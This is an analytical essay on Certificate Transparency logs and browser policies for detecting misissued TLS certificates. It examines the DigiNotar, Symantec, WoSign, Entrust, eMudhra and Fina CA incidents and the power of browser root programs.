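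When a browser connects to a site, a valid SCT shows only that somebody with the log's private key signed a promise to add the certificate to the log. If the certificate is never added, the browser cannot detect this from the SCT. Laurie and colleagues' statement that a browser with a valid SCT "knows that the certificate has been published in a log" is therefore too strong.

The promise is still useful because the operator cannot later deny making it. Once the merge delay has passed, anyone with the SCT can ask for an inclusion proof. If the operator can't supply one, the SCT and the log's contents together show that it broke its promise, and browser makers can stop accepting the log.

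That check can reveal which sites a person visits. If a browser asked a log about bank.example, the log's operator would learn that someone at the browser's IP address uses the bank. Laurie and colleagues suggest asking a trusted third party instead, or requesting proofs for a batch of certificates logged around the same time.

Laurie claims that CT adds no new trusted third party, because anyone can check a log and prove its misbehaviour. This is true of the log's record over time, but during a single connection the browser trusts the logs that signed the SCTs. Requiring SCTs from several logs makes this trust less risky, since an attacker would have to control or deceive all of them.

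The promise may become less important. Google Chrome's *Chrome Browser Update* (2025) announced that Chrome would begin to accept a newer kind of log, and according to Encryption Consulting, these logs add a certificate to the tree before they return the SCT. Google is also exploring a return to proofs inside certificates, because signatures that resist quantum attacks may be more than 20 times as large as today's, and a connection in Chrome often relies on more than five signatures. Google Chrome's *Moving Forward, Together* describes "Merkle Tree Certificates", in which a CA would sign one root for potentially millions of certificates and each website would send a short inclusion proof. As of February 2026, this was a proposal with no adoption date.

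### Checking the log and checking its entries

RFC 6962 assigns checking to auditors and monitors. An auditor tests whether a log is behaving correctly. With two checkpoints, the auditor can request a consistency proof and confirm that entries have only been added to the log, not changed or removed. With a certificate, its SCT and a sufficiently recent checkpoint, it can request an inclusion proof. An auditor does not need a copy of the log and could be a small program inside a browser.

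The auditor also doesn't need to understand the certificates. It hashes a forged certificate for google.com the same way as a genuine one, so it could verify every proof without noticing the forgery.

A monitor downloads every entry under a checkpoint, rebuilds the tree, and confirms that the root matches. It then waits for a new checkpoint, fetches the entries added since the last one, and checks again. If new entries remain unavailable for a long time, the monitor should treat that as misbehaviour by the log. These checks are a form of auditing, but a monitor's main purpose is to look for certificates that should not exist.

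A researcher monitoring the logs can spot a certificate with a forbidden field or an excessive lifetime just by reading it. If a certificate for bank.example is correctly formatted, usually only the bank can tell whether it is false, because the bank knows what it ordered and from which CA.

Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*, a guide from the open-source project behind Chrome, reports that researchers have used CT to find problems at a large number of CAs, including many problems the CAs had not known about. This supports letting outsiders read the records, since CAs and their auditors had missed these faults. However, Chromium gives no figures, and most of the faults that monitors find may be formatting errors, which are easier for outsiders to recognise than a well-made forgery.

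Auditing can reveal that a log's operator has broken a promise to add a certificate. Monitoring is still needed to find false certificates, which can go unnoticed even in a correctly run log, as twelve from Fina CA did in 2024 and 2025.

### How browsers came to require logging

A voluntary log would have done little to expose a CA that wanted to hide something, or an intruder who had broken into one. Google made logging a condition for Chrome to trust a certificate. According to DigiCert, a large CA, Google required logging for EV certificates from 2015 and extended the requirement to all other public website certificates in April 2018.

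People whose browsers did not yet check that certificates were logged also benefited. Site owners wanted certificates that worked in Chrome, so CAs logged them, and monitors could then find mistakes that affected everyone. But an attacker could still use an unlogged certificate against someone using one of those browsers.

At first Chrome required one SCT to come from a log run by Google. O'Brien (2022) announced in *Chrome CT Policy Update* that certificates issued from 15 April 2022 would instead need SCTs from at least two different log operators. This reduced the system's dependence on Google, but it also meant that an attacker no longer needed to defeat a Google log. Hardenize's *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement from CT Policy* pointed out that log operators could still collude to hide a certificate.

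Chrome now requires SCTs from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for one that lasts longer. In both cases, the logs must come from at least two operators. For embedded SCTs, at least one of the logs must still be in good standing when the browser checks.

Certificates that last longer need more SCTs because browsers have more time to drop a log before the certificate expires. If they do, a certificate that relied on that log alone stops working. In his article, Laurie envisaged five logs for certificates that lasted more than 39 months. Certificates can now last at most 200 days, so a CA needs three SCTs only for those near the limit. The maximum falls to 100 days in March 2027, and two SCTs will then be enough for every new certificate unless Chrome changes its rule.

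Apple has adopted rules similar to Chrome's, and Mozilla modelled its policy on them. Android and Firefox require the same numbers of SCTs as Chrome. Several CAs failed to meet Apple's requirements after it updated them. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge with Apple's Update* found certificates that were valid for more than 180 days but had only two SCTs, and GoDaddy had issued the most. Some developers had apparently read "180 days" as six calendar months, which last between 181 and 184 days. Mozilla updated its requirements for log operators in October 2025, and Wilson (2025) said in *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* that the change would keep it aligned with other browsers.

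Chromium applies the browser check only to CAs that browsers or devices trust by default. A company that installs its own CA on employees' computers, or an attacker who installs one on a victim's computer, can therefore issue unlogged certificates that Chromium accepts on those computers. Administrators can also turn off the check in some circumstances.

Chrome stops enforcing the rule if its list of logs is more than 70 days old. Google says this allows new logs to enter service. If Chrome kept enforcing the rule with an old list, it would reject valid certificates because it wouldn't recognise SCTs from new logs. The drawback is that someone who hasn't updated Chrome for ten weeks may lose the protection of CT without knowing it.

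Until 2026, Google did not consider a CA to have broken any rule by issuing unlogged certificates, even though Chrome refused them. Some of DigiCert's customers asked it to keep certificates out of the logs because the domain names revealed private information, such as an unannounced brand or the layout of an internal network. People visiting those sites in a browser would see a warning, but other software could still accept the certificates, and outsiders had no complete record of what a CA had signed.

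Google closed much of this gap with version 1.8 of its root program policy. Since 15 June 2026, CAs in Chrome's root store have had to submit every website precertificate to at least one Chrome-accepted log before issuing the final certificate. The policy only recommends that CAs log final certificates within 24 hours, although DigiCert told its customers that Google required this too.

DigiCert goes further than the rule requires. Since 1 June 2026 it has logged all its public website certificates, including test certificates, and no longer lets customers opt out, according to its *Logging all public trust TLS/SSL certificates to CT logs*. It advises customers who need secrecy to use a private CA that browsers do not trust by default. Chrome's engineers had considered ways to hide domain names in the logs, but every proposal would also have helped attackers and untrustworthy CAs hide certificates.

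The distinction between precertificates and final certificates matters little to a domain owner, because the precertificate already contains the domain name, the key and the name of the CA. The more important change is that an unlogged certificate is now evidence against the CA that issued it. If someone finds a certificate issued after 15 June 2026 and no log contains its precertificate, the CA has broken Google's policy and must explain the failure in a public incident report. An intruder will ignore the rule, so protection against intruders still depends on browsers checking SCTs.

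### DigiNotar under today's rules

At 13:05 on 10 July 2011, the intruder at DigiNotar made a certificate for *.google.com. With today's browsers and logs, if the intruder had not logged the certificate, it would have had no SCTs, and Chrome, Safari and Firefox would have refused it. Unlike Chrome's pins, the SCT requirement would have protected all 46 domain names for which the intruder had certificates.

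The intruder could have tried to get SCTs, since they controlled DigiNotar's CA servers and could probably have signed precertificates there. The logs would have accepted these because browsers still trusted DigiNotar's root. With a merge delay of 24 hours, the entry would have become public by the afternoon of 11 July, 24 days before the mass interception began and 48 days before "alibo" posted the warning. A monitor working for Google would have detected a certificate from a CA that Google didn't use, and browser makers would have had more than three weeks to block DigiNotar.

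The logs would also have given Fox-IT much of the information missing from DigiNotar's own records. They would have held a copy of every false certificate with valid SCTs, including its serial number, and the intruder could not have deleted those copies from inside DigiNotar. Provided that the log operators were honest, any certificate missing from the logs would have been useless against browsers that enforced the rule.

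Fox-IT also worried about backdated certificates. Certificate Transparency would have made these easier to rule out, because an SCT contains a time set by the log, which an intruder at the CA can't alter. When Google phases out a CA, Chrome now uses these times to accept certificates logged before a certain date until they expire and refuse later ones. That could have spared many of DigiNotar's customers from having to replace their certificates urgently, although Mozilla would still have had reason to remove a CA that concealed a break-in.

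But a more patient intruder could have shortened the warning. Anyone can submit a finished certificate to a log, and a server can send the resulting SCTs separately from the certificate during the connection. The intruder could have kept the Google certificate secret until 4 August, logged it that morning, and started using it within minutes. Browsers would have accepted it at once, while the logs could have taken until 5 August to show it to monitors. Google would have needed more time to notice the entry and send out a block. Users might have been exposed for a few days instead of more than three weeks, but anyone who signed in during those days could still have had a password stolen.

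Certificate Transparency helps people detect misissuance but does not prevent it. A CA can still sign a false certificate, the logs will accept it, and browsers will trust it until somebody intervenes. Laurie writes that CT makes it "impossible to misissue a certificate without detection", but his RFC is more precise. It states that the logs do not detect false certificates and depend on domain owners and others to look for them.

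Laurie and Langley also considered an attacker who has help from a log. The log could sign an SCT and never add the certificate, which would fool browsers for a time. Today the attacker would need help from at least two logs with different operators, and each log would risk exposure as soon as someone asked it for an inclusion proof.

For most of the 46 domain names, an honest log would have been enough to make the attack visible. Google could assign staff to read the entries, but a small site's owner would have learned of the attack from the log only if they, or a service they had signed up to, were watching for that name.

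## Symantec, 2015 to 2018: public evidence removes a major authority

Symantec, an American security company, was one of the largest CAs, unlike DigiNotar, a small CA that browser makers dropped within days of the first public report. Symantec's brands included VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL. According to The Nation's *Symantec achieves highest number of SSL certificates issued globally* (2012), it had 811,511 certificates in use that year, over 200,000 more than its nearest competitor. Its own staff and partners issued certificates without making the required checks, and outsiders found some of those certificates in the logs. Nobody is known to have broken into Symantec.

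### An unexpected entry for google.com

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte CA signed an EV precertificate for google.com and www.google.com, which Google had not requested. Chrome had required logging for EV certificates since January, so the precertificate went into logs run by Google and DigiCert, where Google found it. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) reported in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that the precertificate was valid for one day and that Symantec had made it during an internal test. Google blocked the precertificate's key in Chrome and saw no reason to think users had been at risk.

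Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates for domains belonging to five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found more "using only the Certificate Transparency logs and a few minutes of work". Google sent its findings to the other root programs on 6 October. Six days later, after another audit, Symantec disclosed a further 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

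The 2,458 certificates for unregistered names are less serious than the number suggests, because there were no websites to impersonate. According to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a public list of the company's failures, the Baseline Requirements had allowed such test certificates until April 2014. The other certificates named registered domains, and anyone who held the certificates' private keys could have impersonated those sites. Symantec insisted in an incident report that the certificates "at all times were fully controlled within Symantec". Mozilla doubted this because at least the certificate for www.google.com had left the company's network when it was added to a log. Mozilla also thought Symantec's staff would have had access to the private keys.

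Symantec gave three causes. It had kept issuing certificates for unregistered names after the rule changed. Some of its testers could order certificates through old tools without review. And staff responsible for checking applicants had sometimes skipped steps for colleagues. Symantec dismissed three employees.

Google was more troubled that Symantec could not determine the extent of the problem even after a warning and an audit. It asked Symantec to explain publicly why it had missed the certificates Google found, identify the cause of each rule violation, and provide a timetable for repairs. It also wanted an outside security audit to test Symantec's claim that its employees had never had access to the private keys, and to check that nobody could tamper with Symantec's records.

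The demand with the longest-lasting effect was that Symantec log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, almost two years before Chrome required this of all CAs. Sleevi thought wider logging might have exposed the problem sooner.

### CrossCert and the word "test"

On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, reported on Mozilla's security policy mailing list that he had searched the logs for certificates containing words such as "test" and "example". He had found about 270 suspicious ones from several CAs.

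Ayer's message, which Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla copied into the bug report *Symantec: Mis-issued test certificates by CrossCert*, shows how much an outsider could work out from the entries alone. Four certificates named example.com, and ICANN, which owns that domain, told Ayer it had not authorised them. Two others each covered test.com, test1.com, test2.com and eight similar names, most of which belonged to unrelated owners who were unlikely to have applied together. The company details were often nonsense, such as a Korean organisation called "12" in a place called "1". One certificate also named crosscert.com. Ayer could confirm only the example.com cases with the domain's owner, but the rest were hard to explain innocently.

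Symantec traced 127 of the certificates to CrossCert, a Korean company that it allowed to check applicants and issue certificates under its name. Symantec (2017) attributed 94 of them to a new service that let CrossCert's customers try a certificate before buying one. CrossCert had made 21 older ones for customers' tests and 12 for its own tests. Most had already expired or been revoked, and Symantec revoked the remaining 31 the next day.

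Symantec's software flagged any request that contained the word "test" and held it until an authorised person approved it. It flagged many of these requests, but CrossCert's managers approved them. Three of the four example.com certificates did not contain "test", so the software did not flag them. According to Symantec, flags were routine, most were false alarms, and staff cleared most of them after a manual check. But Symantec had no process for reviewing flags that a partner had overridden, so it learned of the overrides from Ayer's post.

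### The dispute over 127 and 30,000

Three other companies, Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur, had the same powers as CrossCert. As root programs asked about these companies, the investigation grew from 127 certificates to all those the four partners had approved. In March 2017, Sleevi wrote that the initial 127 had "expanded to include at least 30,000 certificates", in a post quoted in ma.ttias.be's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*.

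Symantec called this "exaggerated and misleading". In a statement printed in Silicon UK's *Google And Symantec Clash Over Certificate ‘Failures’*, it said that it had identified 127 misissued certificates, "not 30,000", and that they had harmed no consumers. TechTarget reported that Symantec also complained that Google was singling it out.

The two companies were counting different things. In answers to Mozilla in April 2017, Symantec gave the number of active certificates that depended on each partner's checks, and the results so far of its work to check them again:

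| Partner | Active certificates | Checked again | With errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossCert | 10,603 | 8,459 | 200 |
| Certsuperior | 4,430 | 4,316 | 228 |
| Certisign | 13,521 | 8,685 | 34 |
| Certisur | 2,935 | 1,550 | 12 |
| Total | 31,489 | 23,010 | 474 |

About 2 per cent of the rechecked certificates had errors, and 5 per cent of Certsuperior's did. The errors included misspelt company names, imprecise place names and missing documents. Symantec did not report finding any certificate obtained by an impostor, so Google was wrong if it meant that 30,000 certificates were false. But the figure of 127 undercounted the certificates that broke the rules, since the second check had found hundreds more.

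Google's larger figure makes sense as a count of certificates that nobody could vouch for. CrossCert had kept incomplete records of the telephone calls it made to verify applicants, so Symantec could not confirm that the checks had happened and decided to treat each of CrossCert's certificates as a new application. Symantec reviewed the other three partners' own records, but Mozilla pointed out that those might be unreliable too. DigiNotar's investigators had faced a similar difficulty.

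Some people wanted Symantec to revoke all the partners' certificates at once. Symantec refused, arguing that revocation disrupts the businesses that rely on a certificate and should be reserved for clear security risks. But it did stop letting the partners issue website certificates.

### How the audits failed

Symantec told Mozilla that it had trained and examined its partners' staff, but it checked whether they followed the rules only through yearly WebTrust audits, which turned out to have serious gaps.

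CrossCert had given its auditor, Ernst & Young Korea, a full list of the CAs from which it could issue certificates, then shortened the list to save money. The auditor's report did not mention that some CAs had been left out, and Symantec did not notice they were missing until it investigated in 2017.

Certsuperior used an auditor without a WebTrust licence until 2016. It then switched to Deloitte, which was licensed. Deloitte found that poorly trained staff were issuing certificates, the network was insecure, and people had access to the issuing system who should not have had it. The document that was supposed to set out Certsuperior's procedures was illegible, and Mozilla's reviewer asked how Deloitte could have confirmed that the company followed it. Symantec gave Certsuperior 90 days to fix these problems but did not check the certificates it issued in the meantime.

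Certisur's audits covered the general WebTrust criteria for CAs but had omitted the Baseline Requirements ever since root programs began requiring an audit against them. CrossCert's audits had the same gap until 2015. Only Certisign's audits seemed to be in order, though its latest was overdue.

Even a complete audit of CrossCert might have missed the test certificates. The most recent audit covered July 2015 to June 2016, and by Symantec's account CrossCert issued all 127 certificates either before June 2012 or after June 2016. Symantec offered this as a defence. It is true but limited, and it also shows the weakness of relying on yearly audits. CrossCert issued most of the certificates between October 2016 and January 2017, and an auditor would not have examined that period for months, whereas Ayer could search the logs at any time.

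Symantec's auditor, KPMG, was supposed to check that the partners had been audited. Symantec admitted that both it and KPMG had failed to notice that some required audits were missing.

Mozilla called Symantec's reaction to Ayer's report "swift and comprehensive", but was harsher about the years before. It concluded that only luck had kept the other partners from the same misconduct as CrossCert, and that Symantec's claim to have supervised them through audits "rings fairly hollow". Mozilla's list also covers failures unrelated to the four partners. For example, Symantec had given the bank UniCredit a subordinate CA that could issue certificates for any domain. UniCredit repeatedly broke the rules and had no proper audit, and in October 2016 it issued another certificate after agreeing to stop.

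Mozilla was also partly responsible. Symantec's 2015 audits disclosed the test certificates, unauthorised access to the issuing system and a failure to review logs. Mozilla received these reports and did not object, and it later accepted that it could not reasonably punish Symantec for these problems alone.

### Twenty-one months to remove one CA

According to Redmond Magazine (2017), Google first proposed in March 2017 that Chrome ignore the EV status of Symantec's certificates for at least a year and accept new ones only if they were valid for nine months or less. Customers would also have to replace all their existing certificates over a series of Chrome releases.

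In May, after complaints about the disruption, Google replaced this with a milder plan, which Markham forwarded to Mozilla's mailing list (*Google Plan for Symantec posted*, 2017). Symantec would have to let independent CAs check and issue its certificates while it built a new system. Chrome would still recognize the EV status of Symantec certificates. It would phase out certificates issued before 1 June 2016 but continue to trust later ones for the time being if they met its logging rules.

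Google chose that date because Chrome had enforced logging for Symantec's certificates from then on. Domain owners had a reasonable chance of finding any newer certificate issued without their permission, but no such assurance for older ones. Because Google had required logging after the first investigation, it could treat the newer certificates more leniently in the second.

Google wanted the independent CAs to start by 8 August 2017. In July, Medin (2017) explained on Symantec's behalf why this was impossible, in *Symantec Update on SubCA Proposal*. Checking Symantec's applicants took hundreds of people in several countries. The CAs that might take over the work would need to hire comparable numbers, and some had offered to handle only part of it. Connecting their systems to Symantec's would take about 16 weeks. Customers would also have to replace more than 200,000 certificates, and many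 companies freeze changes to their computer systems in December. Medin asked for the older certificates to remain valid until at least May 2018, and preferably until February 2019.

Symantec had a commercial interest in delay. David Ross, who took part in the discussion, thought it wanted to wait until the certificates expired. But there was also a practical reason to delay. If Chrome had dropped Symantec overnight, visitors to a large number of legitimate websites would have seen security warnings, and many would probably have learned to ignore them. DigiNotar's customers had suffered a similar disruption, but there were far fewer of them.

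Google settled on its final dates at the end of July. Markham (2017) told Mozilla's mailing list that Firefox could act sooner but would then be the first browser to break websites. Mozilla adopted a similar schedule.

Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out the stages of the removal. Symantec had chosen another CA, DigiCert, to take over issuing its certificates, and then decided to sell DigiCert its whole certificate business. From 1 December 2017, DigiCert would issue the certificates from its own systems. Chrome 66, due in April 2018, would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and Chrome 70, due that October, would reject everything from Symantec's old systems. Mozilla planned the same two steps for Firefox 60 in May and Firefox 63 in October, with warnings to website developers starting in January.

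Chrome took its last step 21 months after Ayer's post. Until then, web users continued to rely on a CA that Google had publicly said it no longer had confidence in. Symantec's size did not prevent its removal, but it gave the company and its customers much more time to adjust than DigiNotar got.

### A date that the CA cannot falsify

A browser maker can avoid most of this disruption by accepting a CA's existing certificates until they expire and refusing only new ones. To do so, the browser has to know when the CA issued each certificate. It cannot rely on the certificate's start date, because the CA writes that date and, under this policy, has a strong incentive to backdate new certificates so that browsers accept them. Symantec had little reason to backdate certificates, because Chrome was going to reject its older ones first.

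The Chinese CA WoSign had recently shown that this danger was real. The Baseline Requirements had banned new certificates signed with the ageing hash function SHA-1 since 1 January 2016, and browsers planned to enforce the ban by checking a certificate's start date. In July 2016 somebody found that changing one value in a request to another CA, StartCom, produced a SHA-1 certificate signed by WoSign and dated 20 December 2015. *Incidents involving the CA WoSign* (Markham, 2016) describes this and two other failures, including one in which a user who controlled only his own GitHub subdomain obtained a certificate for github.com.

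According to Tom's Hardware's *WoSign, StartCom Certificates Won't Work In Chrome 61 And Beyond*, WoSign denied that it had chosen the date to evade the ban and that it had secretly bought StartCom, until Mozilla and others produced enough evidence to refute both denials. Firefox and Chrome began to phase out the two CAs. Google at first exempted the million most popular websites, then shortened the list with successive versions of Chrome and planned to end all trust with version 61.

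During the discussion in August 2016, Matt Palmer, a participant on Mozilla's list, suggested that browsers ignore the start date on WoSign's certificates and instead use the time in the earliest SCT, which the log sets. If a CA made a certificate in August and dated it July, the SCTs would still show August. The CA would need a log operator's help to falsify that time.

Chrome later adopted this approach for Entrust, a long-established CA. On 27 June 2024 Google (2024) announced that it would stop trusting new Entrust certificates and would use the SCTs to decide which ones were new. Entrust's customers could keep using their existing certificates until they expired. The cut-off came in November, less than five months after the announcement, whereas Symantec's removal had taken more than a year from the final plan. Dickson (2024), in *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included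 in the Chrome Root Store*, called Google's decision firm but said that Entrust might regain trust if it showed "genuine change". Apple and Mozilla also stopped trusting Entrust, which sold its certificate business to the CA Sectigo.

*How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025) explains that the difficulty of removing a CA used to depend largely on how many websites used it. An SCT cut-off makes this number matter less because no site has to replace a certificate early. It also makes the threat of distrusting a large CA more credible.

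Google used an SCT cut-off again in 2025 for Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Chrome stopped accepting certificates they issued after 31 July. Google cited repeated compliance failures and broken promises to improve, according to The Hacker News' *Google Chrome to Distrust Two Certificate Authorities Over Compliance and Conduct Issues* (2025). Apple had already distrusted one of Netlock's roots in November 2024.

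An SCT cut-off makes sense only if the existing certificates are probably sound. On 17 October 2026 a researcher reported that anyone could work out the private keys of eight subordinate CAs belonging to the Indian company eMudhra. Each key should have been an enormous random number, but according to The Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates*, all eight were smaller than 256, and one was 4. Six of these CAs could issue certificates for websites, so an attacker who guessed one of their keys could have impersonated any site. The weak keys had existed since April 2025.

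Chrome and Firefox blocked the eight CAs within hours, Apple two days later and Microsoft the day after that. Mozilla then removed the root above them, and Google scheduled its removal from Chrome for 27 October. The New Indian Express' *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates* (2026) noted that this could disrupt honest sites whose certificates came from the same root. On 22 October eMudhra's board decided to leave the global website certificate business, according to The Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities*.

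Before blocking the six CAs, Google found no website certificates from them in the logs. Up-to-date versions of Chrome, Safari and Firefox all require SCTs, so this absence, unlike a gap in DigiNotar's own records, is good evidence that nobody used the keys against those browsers. Much other software does not require SCTs, so the evidence is much weaker for that software, and nobody can rule out misuse there.

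### The power of the browser makers

Outsiders got the evidence against Symantec from the logs, but a few browser makers decided what to do about it. One of them, Google, was also starting to compete with Symantec as a CA. In a 2017 Let's Encrypt forum discussion begun by sahsanu, in *[OffTopic] Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, one participant wondered, half in jest, whether this competition explained Google's move against Symantec. Another replied that Symantec's failure to follow the Baseline Requirements was a more likely reason.

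The public record supports the second explanation. Ayer, who found the CrossCert certificates, was independent of Google. Symantec confirmed the facts on Mozilla's list. Mozilla, which does not sell certificates, reached much the same conclusion as Google. DigiCert, which bought Symantec's certificate business, gained more directly than Google did.

That answers the charge that Google invented a case against a competitor, but the same evidence gives less support for the penalty Google chose. Google required Symantec to hand its checking to other CAs. Kathleen Wilson, then in charge of Mozilla's root program, was most concerned about Symantec's outside partners, and thought it safer for the company to hire more staff of its own and submit to further audits. Google's plan was adopted instead. It also exempted a small number of independently run CAs beneath Symantec's roots, and by Symantec's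 account the only companies still running such CAs were Google and Apple. The exemption had a sound basis, because both companies had separate systems and audits, but Google was still deciding on an exemption that benefited it.

Google's standard leaves a lot to the company's judgement. Under the policy summarised in Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), a CA's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of continuing to trust it. The principle is sensible, but nobody outside Google can calculate whether a CA meets it, and a small national CA will find it harder than a large one to show its value to users worldwide. *Beyond Distrust, what can a root program do?*, by a former engineer at a CA, argues that root programs should try other measures before full distrust. It gives the example of Let's Encrypt, which once failed to revoke certificates on time. The incident led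 to a new standard that lets a CA tell a website's software to renew early, and Let's Encrypt kept its place in the root stores.

Google's influence also extends to CAs that have done nothing wrong. In December 2026 it announced, in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting CA keys of a widely used type called P-256. Xataka's *Chrome da solo tres meses para retirar una pieza de los certificados* contrasted this three months' notice with the 13 months that Symantec's customers got. The announcement followed an urgent warning from the US National Security Agency about new weaknesses in some cryptographic systems, so Google had a reason to hurry. About a quarter of the certificates that Chrome trusted depended on an affected CA, according to El Destape's *El cambio de seguridad de Chrome que podría mostrar alertas*, but more than 99 per cent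 of those would expire before the deadline. Google also plans a separate root store for quantum-resistant certificates and will set its entry rules, as The Hacker News' *Google Develops Merkle Tree Certificates to Enable Quantum-Resistant HTTPS in Chrome* (2026) describes.

If Google is too lenient with a CA, another root program such as Apple's or Mozilla's can act first to protect users, as Apple did with Netlock. If Google is too harsh, the CA gains little from keeping the trust of Apple and Mozilla, because few site owners will pay for a certificate that produces a warning in Chrome. A company can still choose to trust a rejected CA on its own computers, as Google allowed for Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. This may keep an internal system running, but it does not help a CA whose customers need to reach the public.

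## Fina CA, 2024 to 2025: twelve certificates logged and overlooked

Between February 2024 and August 2025 Fina, Croatia's Financial Agency, issued twelve certificates for the network address 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare, an American internet company, runs a public service at that address and had not authorized them. The certificates went into the public logs, as intended under Certificate Transparency (CT). Cloudflare operates some of those logs and a monitor that warns its customers about new certificates, yet it took no action until 3 September 2025, after outsiders complained. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives a frank account of how this happened.

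The service is a DNS resolver, a server that looks up names such as bank.example and returns their network addresses. Millions of devices use it. About 60 per cent of the queries arrive unencrypted, so anyone along the route can read or change them. Before sending an encrypted query, a device checks the resolver's certificate. The device can't look up the resolver's name before it has a resolver, so it connects directly to the address 1.1.1.1, which the certificate must contain.

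Someone with one of Fina's certificates and its private key could have posed as the resolver, recorded which sites people looked up, and sent them to false addresses. The attacker would also have needed to intercept the victim's traffic, and the victim's device would have needed to trust Fina. Unmitigated Risk (2025) also warned that the attacker would control the victim's secure web sessions. That seems too strong, because a fake bank.example site would still need a certificate for bank.example.

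### More than 18 months in the logs

Fina issued the first certificate on 18 February 2024 and revoked it 33 minutes later. It revoked four others within five minutes of issuing them, but the remaining seven stayed valid for 9 to 102 days. The revocations do not suggest that anyone at Fina had noticed the wrong address, 1.1.1.1. On 18 July 2025, Fina revoked one certificate for that address at 07:01, issued another at 07:05, revoked that at 07:09, and issued a third at 07:13, which was still valid in September.

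Outsiders then raised the alarm over three days:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September, 05:23 | Somebody posts about a possible unauthorised certificate on the discussion site Hacker News |
| 2 September, 04:50 | Cloudflare receives a report through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, and mistriages it |
| 3 September, 02:35 | Cloudflare receives a second report the same way and mistriages that too |
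| 3 September, 10:59 | A report on a public mailing list reaches the right team |
| 3 September, 12:08 | Cloudflare declares an incident, and eight minutes later it notifies Fina and Microsoft |
| 3 September, 21:27 | Microsoft tells Cloudflare that it is blocking the certificates |
| 4 September, 06:33 | Fina revokes the last valid certificate for 1.1.1.1 |

Mistriaging the two reports delayed Cloudflare's response by about 30 hours. That was a small part of the total delay, since the first certificate was by then more than 18 months old. Once the right people knew, they took 69 minutes to declare an incident.

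The evidence was easy to check. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), a message to Mozilla's security policy list on 3 September, listed the serial numbers of the three certificates that were still valid and linked to their entries on two public search sites.

### Why Cloudflare's monitor stayed silent

Cloudflare names three failures. Its monitor did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. It had too little filtering to separate suspicious certificates from the many Cloudflare had ordered itself, and staff could not review them all by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, Cloudflare had not switched them on for all its domains.

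The missing support for IP addresses is enough to explain why Cloudflare overlooked the Fina certificates. Adding it might not have helped much, though, because there were already more alerts than anyone could read.

A narrow rule that flagged any 1.1.1.1 certificate from a CA Cloudflare had not hired would have caught all twelve. The genuine certificate that Cloudflare reproduces came from DigiCert. One of Fina's certificates named its owner as "TEST D.D." of Zagreb, which a person would have found odd at a glance.

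### What Fina said

Fina told Cloudflare that its staff had made the certificates to test its live issuing system and had entered the wrong IP addresses. Symantec's testers had made much the same mistake ten years earlier. Fina also seemed to describe publication in the logs as part of the error, and Cloudflare objected that logging test certificates is correct. But Fina told the press that publication was standard procedure, according to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*.

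Perincic gave a fuller explanation in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, the incident report that Fina filed on Mozilla Bugzilla. Since June 2019, Fina's written policy had allowed internal test certificates without specifying which names or addresses they could contain. Fina's sample checks covered only certificates issued to customers, and the yearly outside audits had not stopped the practice either.

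Outsiders kept finding more improper certificates. One was for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to the software company Oracle, and it brought the total in Fina's report to 13. Others were for private network addresses, which no CA may certify, and for names containing spaces. Fina admitted that it had not been running a linter, a program that checks certificates for technical errors before the CA issues them. A linter should have caught the spaces and the private addresses. It would probably have passed the certificates for 1.1.1.1, a well-formed public address, because linters don't check who controls an address.

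Croatia's supervisor required an audit by a firm that had never audited Fina. The auditor delivered its report in February 2026, when Fina was still accountable to Microsoft's root program.

Nobody outside Fina can confirm its most important claim, that the private keys never left its controlled environment and that it destroyed them before revoking the certificates. Cloudflare searched the history of internet routing and found no sign that false route announcements had diverted traffic for 1.1.1.1. But an attacker with the keys who was already between a user and Cloudflare, such as someone controlling a Wi-Fi hotspot, could have answered the user's queries without Cloudflare seeing anything. There is no evidence of an attack, and the clumsy, repetitive pattern of issuance fits Fina's account of careless testing.

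### Who would have accepted the certificates

Microsoft's root store included Fina, so Windows programs that rely on that store were exposed. The root stores of Android, Apple, Mozilla and Chrome did not include Fina.

Mozilla left Fina out mostly because of paperwork. Fina had applied years earlier in *Add Fina Root CA certificate*, a request filed by pma. Mozilla's reviewers found that the audit statements did not give the period they covered or identify the certificates the auditor had examined, and later the audits were out of date. Mozilla also asked for a self-assessment, which Fina took years to deliver because it was busy with other projects, and then for an argument that Fina's value to users justified the risk. Fina never completed the process. Mozilla had not detected bad certificates, but an applicant that can't produce a current audit should probably be kept out.

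Microsoft also requires a CA to provide "broad value to Windows customers and the internet community", according to Unmitigated Risk, which argues that Fina, with about 201 unexpired certificates, plainly fails this test. That count may understate how much Fina, a state agency, is worth to people in Croatia. Still, someone asked in the Bugzilla discussion how Microsoft had reviewed and approved Fina, and got no answer there.

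Cloudflare calls the detection "a lucky one" because most DNS clients, the programs that send queries to a resolver, don't require signed certificate timestamps (SCTs). To check SCTs as browsers do, a DNS client would need an up-to-date list of trusted logs, which may be why so few do it. If Fina had logged nothing, those clients would still have accepted its certificates, and no one, including Zhang, could have found them by searching the logs. Chrome's 2026 logging rule doesn't change this, because it applies only to CAs in Chrome's root store.

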